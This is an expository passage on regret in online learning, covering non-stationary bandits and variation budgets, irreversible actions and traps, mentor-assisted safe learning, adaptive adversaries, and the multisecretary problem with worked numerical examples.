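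Sublinear regret cannot be guaranteed when the budget V_T grows linearly with T. Let V_T = c × T, with c between 0 and 1. In each round, a fair coin flip selects one of two losses, (x − ½ − c/2)² or (x − ½ + c/2)², for x between 0 and 1. The two losses never differ by more than c, so the sequence stays within the budget. Past rounds contain no information about the next flip, and every action has an expected loss of at least c²/4. The oracle's loss is always zero, so expected regret is at least c² × T/4.

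The impossibility result concerns the worst sequence the budget allows. A sequence with a lot of variation may still be easy, for example if the losses of all actions rise and fall together by the same amount.

### Restarting the learner

Besbes and colleagues obtain sublinear regret by dividing the run into blocks of D rounds and restarting a learner at the beginning of each block, discarding what it had learned. The learner only needs a guarantee against the best fixed action.

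Dynamic regret in a block has two parts. One is the learner's regret against the block's best fixed action, which is at most some known amount G(D). The other is the gap between that fixed action and the dynamic oracle. To bound this gap, let v be the variation within the block and let a be the best action in its first round. Compare a with the best action b in any later round of the block:

- The cost of a has risen by at most v since the first round.
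- In the first round, a cost no more than b.
- The cost of b has fallen by at most v since then.

Action a therefore costs at most 2v more than b, and playing it throughout the block loses at most 2 × D × v to the oracle. The best fixed action does at least as well as a. The variations of all the blocks add up to at most V_T, so

dynamic regret ≤ (T/D) × G(D) + 2 × D × V_T,

with T/D rounded up to a whole number. Longer blocks reduce the first term, because the learner starts from scratch less often, and increase the second, because old data mislead it for longer.

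If G(D) is of order √D, the first term is of order T/√D. Setting D = (T/V_T)^(2/3) makes both terms of order

V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

For a million rounds and V_T = 10, this gives blocks of about 2,150 rounds and a rate term of about 21,500. If the learner's regret in a block of D rounds is exactly √D (exponential weights with ten actions has a bound of 1.07 × √D), the restarts contribute 21,500 and the drift 43,100. The total is 64,600, about three times the rate term. Shorter blocks of 855 rounds minimise the total, reducing it to 51,300.

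Restarts aren't essential. Online gradient descent adjusts the learner's action by small steps down the slope of the cost, and Besbes and colleagues get the same rate with it by keeping the step size constant at a value proportional to (V_T/T)^(1/3). *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) instead computes upper confidence bounds from a sliding window of the most recent w rounds. Its regret bound has one term proportional to w and another proportional to T/√w, the same trade-off as with blocks.

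### Why no policy does better

Besbes and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for convex costs and noisy slopes with a version of the two-world argument. They use two almost flat cost curves, one sloping up and the other down, which differ by at most 2δ. They divide the run into blocks of D rounds and pick one curve at random for each block.

There are about T/D switches, so δ can be as large as V_T × D/(2T). The player needs on the order of 1/δ² noisy observations to tell which curve applies. If the blocks are shorter than that, the player keeps making mistakes to the end of each block, and the average loss per round is of order δ. Longer blocks allow a larger δ, but if they are too long, the player can identify the curve. The block length D that best balances these effects is again of order (T/V_T)^(2/3). The total loss is of order δ × T, which is V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

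The rate amounts to (V_T/T)^(1/3) per decision. The table shows it for a million rounds, with constants set to one.

| V_T | Block length | Rate term | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2,154 | 21,544 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 464,159 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

As V_T approaches T, the blocks shrink to a single round, which leaves the learner no time to learn. The bound becomes useless well before that. With constants included, it is three times the rate term, so it exceeds T once V_T is above T/27, or about 37,000.

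Even a little drift can raise regret. In a fixed environment, regret for these problems is of order √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds, compared with 10,000 when V_T = 1. The √T rate returns only when the total variation is below about 1/√T, which is 0.001 here. Regret is lower for strongly convex costs, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. With noisy slopes, it is of order log T without drift and √(V_T × T) with drift, or about 3,160 for V_T = 10.

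### Other ways to measure change

Path length measures how far the oracle's action moves in total. Zhao and colleagues report that the best possible regret against any sequence of actions with path length P is of order √(T × (1 + P)) for convex costs. A third measure is the number of times the environment changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, give the best rate as √(L × T), where L is the number of stretches between changes.

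These measures can disagree completely. Suppose the player sets a dial x between 0 and 1 in each of a million rounds:

| Cost in round t | Variation | Path length | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in odd rounds, x + 1 in even rounds | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00001x in odd rounds, 0.00001(1 − x) in even rounds | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Distance between x and t/T | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
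| x in the first half, 1 − x in the second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first environment is easy because 0 is always the best setting, but only the path length reflects this. In the second, the best setting jumps from one end to the other every round, yet no policy can lose more than 10 in total. The third drifts slowly and looks hard only when measured by the number of changes. In the last, the variation budget gives the weakest guarantee, with a rate of 10,000 against about 1,400 for the other two measures. Figures near a million are rounded.

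Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, show that path length can also fail to distinguish problems that differ in important ways. In their examples, the player estimates a changing average from one noisy observation per round. The path lengths are all about √T over T rounds, or 1,000 for a million rounds. In one example, the average alternates between two values 0.001 apart. A million observations are barely enough to detect this difference, so the player can ignore it. In another, the average also moves in steps of 0.001, but it keeps the same direction for 100 rounds at a time, producing swings of 0.1.

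Huang and Wang therefore divide the run into segments in which the drift is no larger than the statistical error. Up to constants, the alternating average needs one segment and the swinging average needs 10,000. Their regret bound for strongly convex costs is proportional to the number of segments, up to logarithmic factors, while a bound based on path length is about 10,000 in both cases.

The variation budget can also overstate changes that affect only a few actions, because it uses the maximum change over all actions. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2018) give a pricing example in which the revenue curve changes only within a narrow range of prices, and they average the change over all prices instead. This improves the rate. If the revenue changes by up to 0.001 within 0.1% of the price range, regret per round falls from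 about 0.1 to 0.03, ignoring constants. The advantage shrinks as the number of prices to set grows. They also argue that regret can be sublinear even if the maximum change stays at 1 in every round while the range shrinks to nothing. This can't happen under the conditions of their theorems, which bound the curve's slope, because a curve with bounded slope can't change by 1 within a vanishing range.

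### When the drift is unknown

Choosing the block length in the restart method requires knowing V_T. If the player plans for V_T = 10 and the true value is 100, the bound is about 452,000, compared with 139,000 when the block length is chosen for 100. If the true value is 1,000, the bound exceeds a million and guarantees nothing. Besbes and colleagues left open how far a policy could adapt to an unknown V_T.

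A player who sees the costs of all actions can try several step sizes at once. Online gradient descent with step size η has dynamic regret of order (1 + P)/η + η × T, so the best step size is about √((1 + P)/T). For a million rounds, this lies between 0.001 and roughly 1, whatever the path length P. Eleven copies of the learner, each with twice the step size of the one before, cover that range. A second learner, such as exponential weights, combines the copies according to their past costs, which adds regret of only about 1,100 if costs lie between 0 and 1. Lijun Zhang and others reached the optimal rate this way in 2018, according to Zhao and colleagues, whose own version has lower regret when the slopes of the costs change little or when the oracle's total cost is small.

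Huang and Wang's method uses the data to choose how far back to look. In each round, it tries longer and longer windows of past data and uses the longest one whose decision does not perform significantly worse on recent data than the decisions based on shorter windows. They tested it on nurse staffing with records of emergency department visits in New York City. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week. Their method cost between 3% and 64% less than the alternatives they tried.

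With bandit feedback, an action that the player has abandoned may become the best without the player noticing. Cheung and colleagues' "bandit-over-bandit" method treats the choice of window length as another bandit problem. It divides the run into blocks and uses Exp3 to pick a window length for each block based on the rewards from earlier blocks. In Wei and Luo's comparison, not knowing the drift adds regret of order T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 when T is a million rounds.

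Wei and Luo's own method, MASTER, avoids this extra term. It takes an ordinary learner such as UCB1 and schedules copies of it that start at random times and run for different lengths of time. At each step, the player follows the shortest scheduled copy and pauses the others. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and long ones can detect small changes. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. MASTER restarts everything if rewards fall well short of these estimates, which suggests that conditions have worsened, or if a copy earns much more than an earlier estimate, which suggests that some action has improved. Its regret is of order √(L × T) or V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate even for a player who knows L and V_T.

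These logarithmic factors are very large. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, prove that MASTER can't detect any change in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds. In such runs, the thresholds of its tests exceed 1, but the gaps they measure can't, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. MASTER then behaves much like a policy that restarts at random. Its regret bound is larger than T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴, and for a million rounds the bound is at least 1.4 billion. In their simulations of bandits with occasional abrupt changes, policies that restart after a standard statistical test for change consistently did better than MASTER.

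### Costs with many local minima

Most of these results rely on convex costs, for which a player who keeps moving downhill approaches the global minimum. Without convexity, finding the best action can be intractable even if the cost function never changes. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) therefore replaces the dynamic oracle with a local test. The loss in each round is the distance the action would move in one gradient step, divided by the step size. This loss is zero if no small change in the action would reduce the cost to first order, as at a local minimum. Local regret is the sum of these losses.

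Hallak proves that local regret is also linear in the worst case if nothing limits how the costs change. The relevant budget is the total change in the gradients. Suppose that after seeing each cost function, the player takes gradient steps until the local loss is below a small tolerance, then plays that action in the next round. The local loss in that round is at most the tolerance plus the change in the gradient. Local regret is therefore at most a constant plus the budget plus the sum of the tolerances.

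If the budget is of order T^α, with α below 1, suitable tolerances give local regret of order T^α. A player who takes only one gradient step per round has a weaker bound, of order T^((1+α)/2). For a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, these rates are 1,000 and about 31,600, but achieving the first may take on the order of 10¹² gradient computations in total. Both bounds assume exact gradients, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates for noisy feedback.

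For convex costs, dynamic regret is at most a constant times local regret, so a sublinear bound on local regret implies a sublinear bound on dynamic regret. An older measure, which applies the local test to the average of recent cost functions, lacks this property. In Hallak's example, the cost alternates between x and −x, for x between −1 and 1. The average over any even number of consecutive rounds is zero everywhere, so a player who always chooses 0 passes the test, but their dynamic regret grows by 1 each round.

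## Actions that cannot be undone

In most of the problems so far, a bad action loses reward only in the round in which the learner takes it. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the first action determines all later rewards. One of the two possible actions leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 in every round, and the other leads to Hell, where it is 0. The learner doesn't know which action leads where, and can't leave either place once there.

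The wrong first action loses T over T rounds, so by the two-world argument every policy has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two cases. The mail filter in that argument never receives feedback that shows which world it is in. Here the learner can tell after one round, but it can't use the information because its first action cannot be undone.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, explain why learning needs extra assumptions when errors are permanent. An untried action might lead to Heaven, so the learner can't ignore it, or to Hell, so the learner can't risk it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a "trap" if regret must grow linearly once the learner has reached it.

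### Definitions of regret that overlook a disaster

An oracle that starts in the same state as the learner but chooses its own actions earns T in Heaven, so a learner in Hell has a regret of T against it. Another common definition compares the learner in each round with an oracle in the learner's current state. In Hell that oracle earns nothing either, so the learner loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, for a total regret of 1 however long the run.

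Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, study a measure of the second kind,

Σ_t ((1 − γ) × V(s_t) − r_t),

where s_t is the learner's state in round t and r_t is its reward. V(s) is the most that any policy can expect from state s onwards if a reward k rounds ahead counts for only γ^k of its value, and the factor 1 − γ turns this into an average per round. The usual name is γ-regret, though it has nothing to do with the approximate γ-regret used for routing and clustering. With S states and A actions, some policies keep it to the order of √(S × A × T/(1 − γ)) even if there are traps.

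Episodic regret can also fail to measure the lasting harm of a trap. It divides the run into episodes and compares the learner in each one with an optimal policy for that episode. Either the environment resets between episodes, or the comparison takes the learner's earlier actions as given, so a trap adds no regret after the episode in which the learner enters it. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low episodic regret in general environments eventually enter every trap they come across, because they explore at random. This is acceptable in a simulator but not when controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery.

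### Mistakes with a way back

Most guarantees for whole runs assume that the learner can always recover. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner sees which of S states the environment is in and takes one of A actions. The state and action determine the expected reward and the probability of each next state. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy eventually gets from the first to the second. Its diameter D is the largest expected number of rounds needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

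A learner can undo any mistake in these MDPs, but they exclude essentially every real system with irrevocable decisions, according to *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026). For example, a machine that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back up.

Suppose Hell has a door that opens with probability 0.001 each time the learner tries it, and one action in Heaven leads back to Hell. Getting from Hell to Heaven now takes 1,000 rounds on average, so the diameter of these two states is 1,000. A learner that keeps trying the door after a wrong first action loses about 1,000 in expected reward, even if the run lasts a million rounds. In a run of 500 rounds, however, the door helps little, because the learner has a 61% chance of still being in Hell at the end.

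*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) reviews the known rates for regret against a model oracle. Every policy has regret of order √(D × S × A × T) or more in some communicating MDP. UCRL2, the policy that Auer and others published with this lower bound, has regret of order D × S × √(A × T). It keeps a set of MDPs that are consistent with the data and follows the policy with the highest average reward in any of them. It replans when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled.

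Later bounds replace the diameter with the "span", the largest difference the starting state makes to an optimal policy's total reward in the long run. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. A room with no reward that is hard to find and easy to leave adds a lot to the diameter but little to the span.

Boone and Zhang found the first computationally tractable policy that reaches the optimal regret rate, √(span × S × A × T), without knowing the span. With 10 states (S), 4 actions (A), a span of 10 and a million rounds (T), this gives a regret of 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But Zamir and colleagues calculate that Boone and Zhang's bound reaches this rate only when T exceeds span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰ × A²⁰, which is about 10⁶² in this example. Zamir and colleagues' own policy needs span² × S³ × A rounds, or 400,000.

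### Posterior sampling in general environments

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption of a finite number of states. The environment can depend on the whole history, but it must belong to a countable set, such as all computable environments. The learner gives every environment in the set a positive prior probability and uses posterior sampling. It follows the optimal policy for each sampled environment for one "effective horizon", rather than resampling every round as in the bandit version, because a plan may take many rounds to produce reward.

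The effective horizon is the number of rounds ahead that contain all but a small share ε of the remaining weight that the learner's discounting gives to future rewards. The learner lets ε shrink over time.

Leike and colleagues prove that the policy's expected discounted reward from the current round onwards approaches the best possible from the same position. This does not rule out disaster, because once the learner is stuck where no action can improve its reward, every policy is optimal. They warn that a learner with this property has to explore all the traps, since any of them might hide a high reward. To prove that undiscounted regret over the whole run is sublinear, they need conditions on both the environment and the discounting.

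The condition on the environment is recoverability. Suppose one learner follows the optimal policy from the start, while another behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 rounds and then switches to it. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected discounted rewards from round t onwards tends to zero as t grows.

The condition on discounting has three parts, each of which prevents a particular failure:

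- Every round has a positive weight. Otherwise the learner might take very bad actions in rounds with no weight.
- The weights never increase. If they went up and down, the learner could save its worst actions for the rounds with low weights.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than t. If it grew in proportion to t, the learner might again and again spend a fixed share of the run so far on exploration.

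Whether an environment is recoverable also depends on the discounting. Geometric discounting, where each round has γ times the weight of the one before, satisfies all three parts of the discounting condition, but its effective horizon never grows. With γ = 0.99, all but 1% of the weight lies in the next 460 rounds or so. A learner in the Hell with a door can then expect an average discounted reward of about 0.09, compared with 1 in Heaven. The gap is the same in round one million as in round one, so the environment isn't recoverable, despite its finite diameter.

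Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t instead. At round 10,000, 99% of the remaining weight lies in the next 940 rounds, and at round one million, it lies in the next 9,200. This horizon eventually becomes much longer than the 1,000 rounds needed to escape, so the loss from being in Hell tends to zero. But the horizon shrinks relative to t, from 9% at round 10,000 to 1% at round one million.

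Without recoverability, even a learner that knows the environment and follows the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose it must choose once between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 in each of the next ten rounds and nothing afterwards, and the second gives ½ in every round forever. With γ = 0.9, the average discounted reward is 0.65 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first and collects a total of 10. Over 10,000 rounds the second option would have given 5,000, so the regret is 4,990. The learner does badly because its objective gives too little weight to the distant future and it can't reverse its choice later.

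The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues consider one unlikely to exist for such large classes of environments. Early losses can also be high. Suppose one action always yields a reward of 0.999, one of 1,000 others yields 1, and the remaining 999 yield 0. A player who always takes the first action has a regret of 1 over 1,000 rounds. Posterior sampling first tries about 500 of the other actions, so its regret is about 500.

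### Opponents that remember

A learner's actions can also have lasting effects through an opponent who reacts to them, as with the trader whose purchases move the price. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret against the best fixed action loses much of its meaning in such cases. Let f_t(x₁, ..., x_t) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to x_t. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total loss with

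min over y of Σ_t f_t(x₁, ..., x_{t−1}, y),

where the opponent still reacts to the learner's past actions although the oracle is playing y. Policy regret compares it with

min over y of Σ_t f_t(y, ..., y),

which is what the learner would have lost by actually playing y throughout.

No policy can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof uses another version of Heaven or Hell. Given any policy, the opponent picks an action z that the policy takes in round 1 with positive probability p. The loss is 0 in round 1. In every later round it is 1 if the learner started with z, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is p × (T − 1), while any other fixed action would have lost nothing. With two actions, the opponent can choose z so that p is at least ½. Ordinary regret is zero, because the learner's current action never affects its current loss.

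A learner can reduce its ordinary regret by making the oracle do worse. If some action always causes the opponent to set every loss to 1 in the next round, a learner that repeats this action has almost no ordinary regret, because every alternative then has the same loss. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that, against some opponents, one sequence of actions has sublinear ordinary regret but linear policy regret, and another has sublinear policy regret but linear ordinary regret.

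Sublinear policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m actions. Arora and colleagues divide the run into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The learner repeats one action throughout each batch and passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats the batch as a single round. The opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch in the first m rounds, but after that it has seen only the current action. If the bandit algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then

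policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + m × T/τ + τ.

If R(J) = √J, m = 1 and there are a million rounds, then with batches of 100 the first two terms are 10,000 each, and all the terms add up to 20,100. In general, a bandit algorithm with √T regret gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir) shows that this rate is often the best possible. The table gives the optimal rates up to logarithmic factors.

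| Opponent | Learner sees all losses | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past actions | √T | √T |
| Ignores past actions but charges for each switch | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers a limited number of actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

To prove the lower bound for switching costs, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the loss of one action follow a random walk. The loss of the other follows the same walk, but is always higher or always lower by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk, so it has to switch to find out which action is better. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, the difference is 0.01, and the learner needs on the order of 10,000 switches to detect it, for a total cost of about 10,000 at 1 per switch. If it switches too rarely to detect the difference, it may lose an extra 0.01 in every round, which also adds up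 to 10,000.

The random walk is essential to this result. If each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner needs only about log log T switches to keep its regret close to √T.

### Benchmarks with a memory of their own

Nearly linear regret can also arise when the environment doesn't react. Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz's *Chasing Ghosts* describes a driver who takes one of three routes to work each day. The driver knows a rule that uses today's satisfaction with the journey to pick tomorrow's route. If the driver starts on the right route and always follows the rule, the journeys will be good, but the driver doesn't know which route to start on. There are therefore three reference policies, which differ only in their first action.

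A driver who could see the satisfaction from all three routes each day could work out what each policy would have done, and keep regret to the order of √T. But the driver sees only the satisfaction from the route taken. After leaving a reference policy, the driver no longer knows which route that policy would be on, and can return to it only by guessing correctly. Even if one policy always earns 1 and the others always earn 0, the driver can't find out which one earns 1.

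Sublinear regret is still possible, because the driver only needs to get back onto the good policy's path, not to identify where it started. If that path pays the same reward every day, the driver can switch occasionally until the recurring reward becomes apparent, and then switch again whenever the reward falls short of it. Feige and colleagues extend this idea to arbitrary rewards. With k policies of at most S states each, their algorithm's regret is of order

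√(k × S) × T × log log T/(log T)^(1/4).

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of T/(log T)^(3/2), which is about T/51, or 19,000, at a million rounds. The upper bound is useless at any realistic horizon because, even with k × S and the constant factor both set to one, it exceeds T at a million rounds and stays above T until T has more than 2,000 digits.

### Asking a mentor

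In Heaven or Hell, a learner who can ask someone who knows which choice leads to Heaven needs to ask only once. Learning in a large environment while asking less and less often is harder.

Kosoy's learner can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, dropping hypotheses that have become very unlikely. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates. Delegation is informative because it happens when the hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do.

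Kosoy uses geometric discounting, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T. Regret is then of order T^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). The regret bound also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For ten hypotheses this factor is 32, so the bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds a million, even if all other constants are one. However, the learner can become far better than its advisor. In a bandit problem, which has no traps, an advisor who acts at random is good enough, although a learner that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret.

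*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses another method, from Maillard and others (2019), in which the learner asks for trial runs from its current state. In the worst case, both its regret and the number of trial runs are linear. The 2024 paper also proves a limit on how much a mentor can help. Suppose each round presents a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. The other action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million rounds must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses will be wrong. It has only about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor's own actions are always safe.

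As T grows, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment of this type. The mentor's policy must therefore come from a limited set. The 2024 paper and its 2025 successor assume that the learner knows this set and that the set has finite Littlestone dimension d, or finite VC dimension if the states are smoothed.

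They also assume that advice carries over between similar states. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a similar 3.1 mm spot. The learner doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from earlier ones.

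The 2025 result is for MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. Its regret compares the learner with the mentor, each starting from the same state and going its own way. The proof has three reductions:

1. *From constant feedback to occasional questions.* If the learner saw the mentor's action after every round, it could predict these actions with at most d mistakes. Instead, it asks at random in about k of the T rounds and learns only from those, which raises the bound on mistakes to the order of d × T/k.
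2. *From few mistakes to harmless ones.* Before taking an action, the learner looks for the nearest state in which the mentor recommended that action. If this state is more than ε away, the learner asks. Each remaining mistake then adds at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe.
3. *From safety to reward.* The regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total added risk. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues consider what the mentor would earn in the states that the learner visits. One part of the regret comes from taking worse actions in these states, and the other from being in worse states than the mentor. The second reduction holds for every risk function that satisfies the similarity assumption, so it limits both parts.

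Besides the k random questions, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε^n questions to cover an n-dimensional state space. With suitable k and ε, the total added risk tends to zero at a rate of T^(−1/(2n+2)). Regret and the number of questions are then both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The table sets all constants to one.

| Dimensions | Rate | At a million rounds | Rounds until the rate is 1% of T |
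|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 31,623 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 533,670 | 10⁴⁴ |

Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the reason the bound is so weak in many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinitely many states when the learner can always recover. Their learner ignores rewards and learns only from the mentor, so they suggest that a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. One of its steps takes too much computation, and it relies on exact distances between states, whereas reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. Unlike Kosoy's learner, it is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor.

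## Allocating limited resources against an oracle that sees every arrival

A manager can't undo a hire, but a bad hire takes up only one post, whereas the wrong first choice in Heaven or Hell ruins the whole run. If the manager also knows how candidates' values are distributed, regret can stay below a fixed number no matter how many candidates there are, even against an oracle that sees all of them in advance.

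The simplest example is the *multisecretary problem*. Unlike in the secretary problem, the manager has B posts to fill and knows the distribution from which the T candidates' values are independently drawn. The manager must still hire or reject each candidate on the spot. The path oracle sees all T values beforehand and hires the B best candidates.

Turning down a good candidate often does no harm, because the manager can hire an equally good one later, whereas a wrong guess in the coin game loses a point for good.

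### Candidates worth 1 or 2

Suppose each candidate is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. The manager should always hire a 2, so the only decision is whether to hire a 1. Say a 1 arrives when 500 posts are open and 1,000 candidates are still to come.

- Hiring the 1 is a mistake if at least 500 of the remaining candidates are worth 2, because the 1 then takes a post that a 2 could have had. This happens about 51% of the time and loses 1.
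- Rejecting the 1 is a mistake only if the manager needs every remaining candidate, including this one, to fill the posts. With 1,000 candidates still to come for 500 posts, that is impossible.

The manager should therefore reject the candidate worth 1. In the other 49% of cases, the oracle needs some candidates worth 1, but later ones are just as good.

The same reasoning gives a policy for the whole run, which is to hire every 2 while posts last and to hire a 1 only when open posts outnumber the candidates still to come. This policy fills every post and never gives a 1 a post that a 2 could have had. It matches the oracle on every sequence of candidates, so its regret is zero.

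A manager who doesn't adapt does worse. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates for 5,000 posts, and the manager decides in advance to hire only 2s. The number of 2s differs from 5,000 by about 40 on average, and shortfalls account for half of that, so on average about 20 posts stay empty and the regret is about 20. With a million candidates for 500,000 posts, the regret is about 200. Vera and Banerjee (2019), in *The Bayesian Prophet*, credit Arlotto and Gurvich with the general result that every static policy, meaning one that fixes its acceptance rule in advance, has regret of at least order √T.

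### The Bayes Selector

With three possible values, either hiring or rejecting a candidate of middle value can be a mistake. Suppose candidates are worth 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a candidate worth 2 arrives with 900 still to come. On average, 300 of those will be worth 3 and 600 will be worth at least 2. Hiring the candidate is a mistake if the later 3s alone could fill all the open posts, and rejecting the candidate is a mistake if there are too few later 2s and 3s to fill them.

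| Open posts | Hiring the 2 is a mistake | Rejecting the 2 is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About half the time | Almost never |
| 450 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 600 | Almost never | About half the time |

However many posts are open, at least one of the two decisions is almost certainly safe. Vera and Banerjee's *Bayes Selector* applies this idea to any problem in which the player can estimate such probabilities:

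1. Observe the new arrival.
2. For each possible action, estimate the probability that it is a mistake. An action is a mistake if an oracle with the player's current resources, who could see all later arrivals, would earn less by taking it than by taking some other action.
3. Take the action with the lowest probability.
4. Update the resources and wait for the next arrival.

The manager doesn't need exact probabilities. In the example, it is enough to hire the 2 if at least 450 posts are open, halfway between 300 and 600, and to reject it otherwise.

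### Adding up the mistakes

Vera and Banerjee bound the regret with a method they call *compensated coupling*. Let V(t, s) be the most that an oracle could earn from the last t arrivals, starting with resources s. Suppose that the player has resources s_t before one of these arrivals, earns r_t from it and is left with s_{t−1}. In hindsight, the player's action loses

L_t = V(t, s_t) − r_t − V(t − 1, s_{t−1}).

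This loss is zero if the action was one of the oracle's best choices, and positive if it was a mistake. When we add up the losses over the whole run, every V cancels except V(T, s_T), which is the oracle's total reward. Therefore

regret = Σ_t L_t.

The name "compensated coupling" comes from imagining an oracle that has to copy the player's actions and receives L_t as compensation. Suppose a manager has one post to fill and the candidates, in order, are worth 3, 2, 3 and 1. Rejecting the first candidate loses nothing, because another 3 is coming. Hiring the second loses 1, which is also the total regret. A proof that compared the manager with an oracle who hired the first candidate would count two disagreements. In compensated coupling, the oracle replans from the manager's position after each decision, so the proof has to follow only the manager's path.

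The identity holds for any policy, and also for costs. Suppose a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and decides to rent for five days and then buy. The season turns out to last 12 days. Renting loses 1 on each of the first two days, when more than ten days remain. Buying on the sixth day, with only seven days left, loses 3. The regret is 5, the difference between the skier's cost of 15 and the oracle's cost of 10.

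If no mistake can lose more than L_max, taking expectations gives

R(T) ≤ L_max × Σ_t P(mistake with t arrivals left).

The regret therefore stays bounded if these probabilities have a finite sum. In the multisecretary problem, let p_j be the probability that a candidate belongs to class j, and q_j the probability that a candidate is better than class j. When a candidate of class j arrives with b posts open and t candidates still to come, the manager hires the candidate if b/t is at least q_j + p_j/2 and otherwise rejects them.

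Hiring can be a mistake only if at least b of the remaining candidates are better, which means that their number exceeds its average by at least p_j × t/2. Rejecting can be a mistake only if fewer than b are at least as good, which means that their number falls short of its average by more than p_j × t/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, either event has a probability of at most exp(−p_j² × t/2). These probabilities add up to at most 2/p_j² over all t. Since a candidate belongs to class j with probability p_j, the expected number of mistakes with this class is at most 2/p_j. Hiring the best class is never a mistake, so

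R(T) ≤ r_max × Σ_j 2/p_j,

where r_max is the highest value and the sum leaves out the best class.

If values of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, the bound is 3 × (6 + 6) = 36, however many candidates and posts there are. In this bound, all but 0.4% of the expected mistakes fall within the last 100 or so decisions. A much larger number of mistakes is also unlikely, because a manager who makes d mistakes must make at least one with d or more candidates still to come, and the chance of such an early mistake shrinks exponentially with d. In the example, the probability of 150 or more mistakes is at most 0.3%, even with a million candidates.

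If each of the policy's estimated probabilities is off by at most Δ_t, the bound rises by 2 × r_max × Σ_t Δ_t. An error of 1/t² adds at most about 3.3 × r_max in total, but a constant error of 1% adds 200 × r_max over 10,000 candidates.

### Why average demand is a poor benchmark

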